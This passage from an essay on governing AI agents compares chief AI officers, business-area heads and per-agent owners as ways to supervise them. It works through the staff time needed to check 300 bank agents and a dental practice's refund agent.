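US federal agencies use a version of the single executive. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires each agency to have a chief AI officer, who can waive the minimum safeguards for a particular high-impact use after giving written reasons. Companies also have chief AI officers, and PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) describes them coordinating the work across a business. At board level, Citigroup's technology committee reviews management's policies and standards for generative AI, according to the company's 2025 filing, which Wenger quotes.

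A single executive can apply one standard everywhere and is the person most likely to notice that 20 agents depend on the same model. But she probably knows little about overdraft fees, and her appointment may make the head of retail banking feel less responsible for refunds. She can also become a bottleneck. If she spent two hours approving each of 300 agents, the approvals would take 15 working weeks.

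Leaving agents to the heads of business areas is the natural approach under the Senior Managers Regime. Lockheed Martin's board divides its own work in a similar way. According to the company's 2025 filing, which Wenger quotes, the full board keeps primary oversight of AI, while the audit committee looks at its use in finance and another committee at its use in classified programmes. The retail executive, for example, understands her customers and controls the testing budget, but she may have 30 agents in her area and not know what most of them do. Ten heads may also set ten different standards, and an agent that works across two areas may get little attention from either head.

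The Australian government's AI policy, as revised in December 2025, provides for both a senior official in each agency and an accountable owner for each significant AI use. In the private sector, PwC Singapore has a "use case owner" for its report-writing agents. An owner can know one agent well enough to notice when it starts behaving oddly. But the refunds manager can't fund better tests or renegotiate the vendor's contract, so she needs an executive above her who can.

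For the refund agent, the best choice is an owner who reports to the retail executive, as long as the executive still answers for the limits and the budget. The bank would also need a small central team to keep the register and watch for faults that agents share. Suppose an update makes 20 agents slightly worse on the same morning. Each owner might dismiss the change as a bad day, but the central team would see the pattern and could stop all 20 agents. This combination seems likely to work but is unproven. A large bank could test it by using different arrangements in different divisions and comparing how quickly each one stops a faulty agent.

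### Hundreds of agents, or only eight staff

The operations manager with 300 agents has eight minutes a week for each because the bank treats them all alike. Suppose 20 of them can move money or change regulated records, and each takes two and a half hours a week to check. The other 280 do work such as summarising meetings, and each needs 15 minutes a month. The total is about 66 hours a week, which is less than two full-time jobs. If 30 owners who already work near the agents shared the checking, each would spend a little over two hours a week on it.

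The bank could also limit how many agents one person may own. Five of the risky kind would take more than 12 hours a week, which is probably as much as a manager with another job can do properly. Once a manager reached the limit, anyone who wanted to launch another agent would have to find a different owner or retire an old agent. That might annoy people with good ideas for agents, but it would make them consider how much time supervision would take before launching one.

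A small organisation can't copy the bank's departments. A dental practice with eight staff, for example, might use an agent to refund cancelled appointments and update patients' records. It has no risk department or internal auditors, and it can't get a software company to change its standard contract.

A dental practice can still get most of the protection cheaply. The practice manager would own the agent, and one of the dentists would be her deputy. The practice could pay refunds from a separate account with no overdraft and keep £500 in it, so the agent couldn't lose more than that before someone topped it up. The agent would draft changes to patients' records, and a receptionist would approve them. Once a month, the dentist would compare 20 entries with the original notes.

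If supervising the agent takes half an hour a week and the agent saves five hours, supervision uses a tenth of the time saved. The agent shouldn't have access to patients' records if nobody can spare that half hour.
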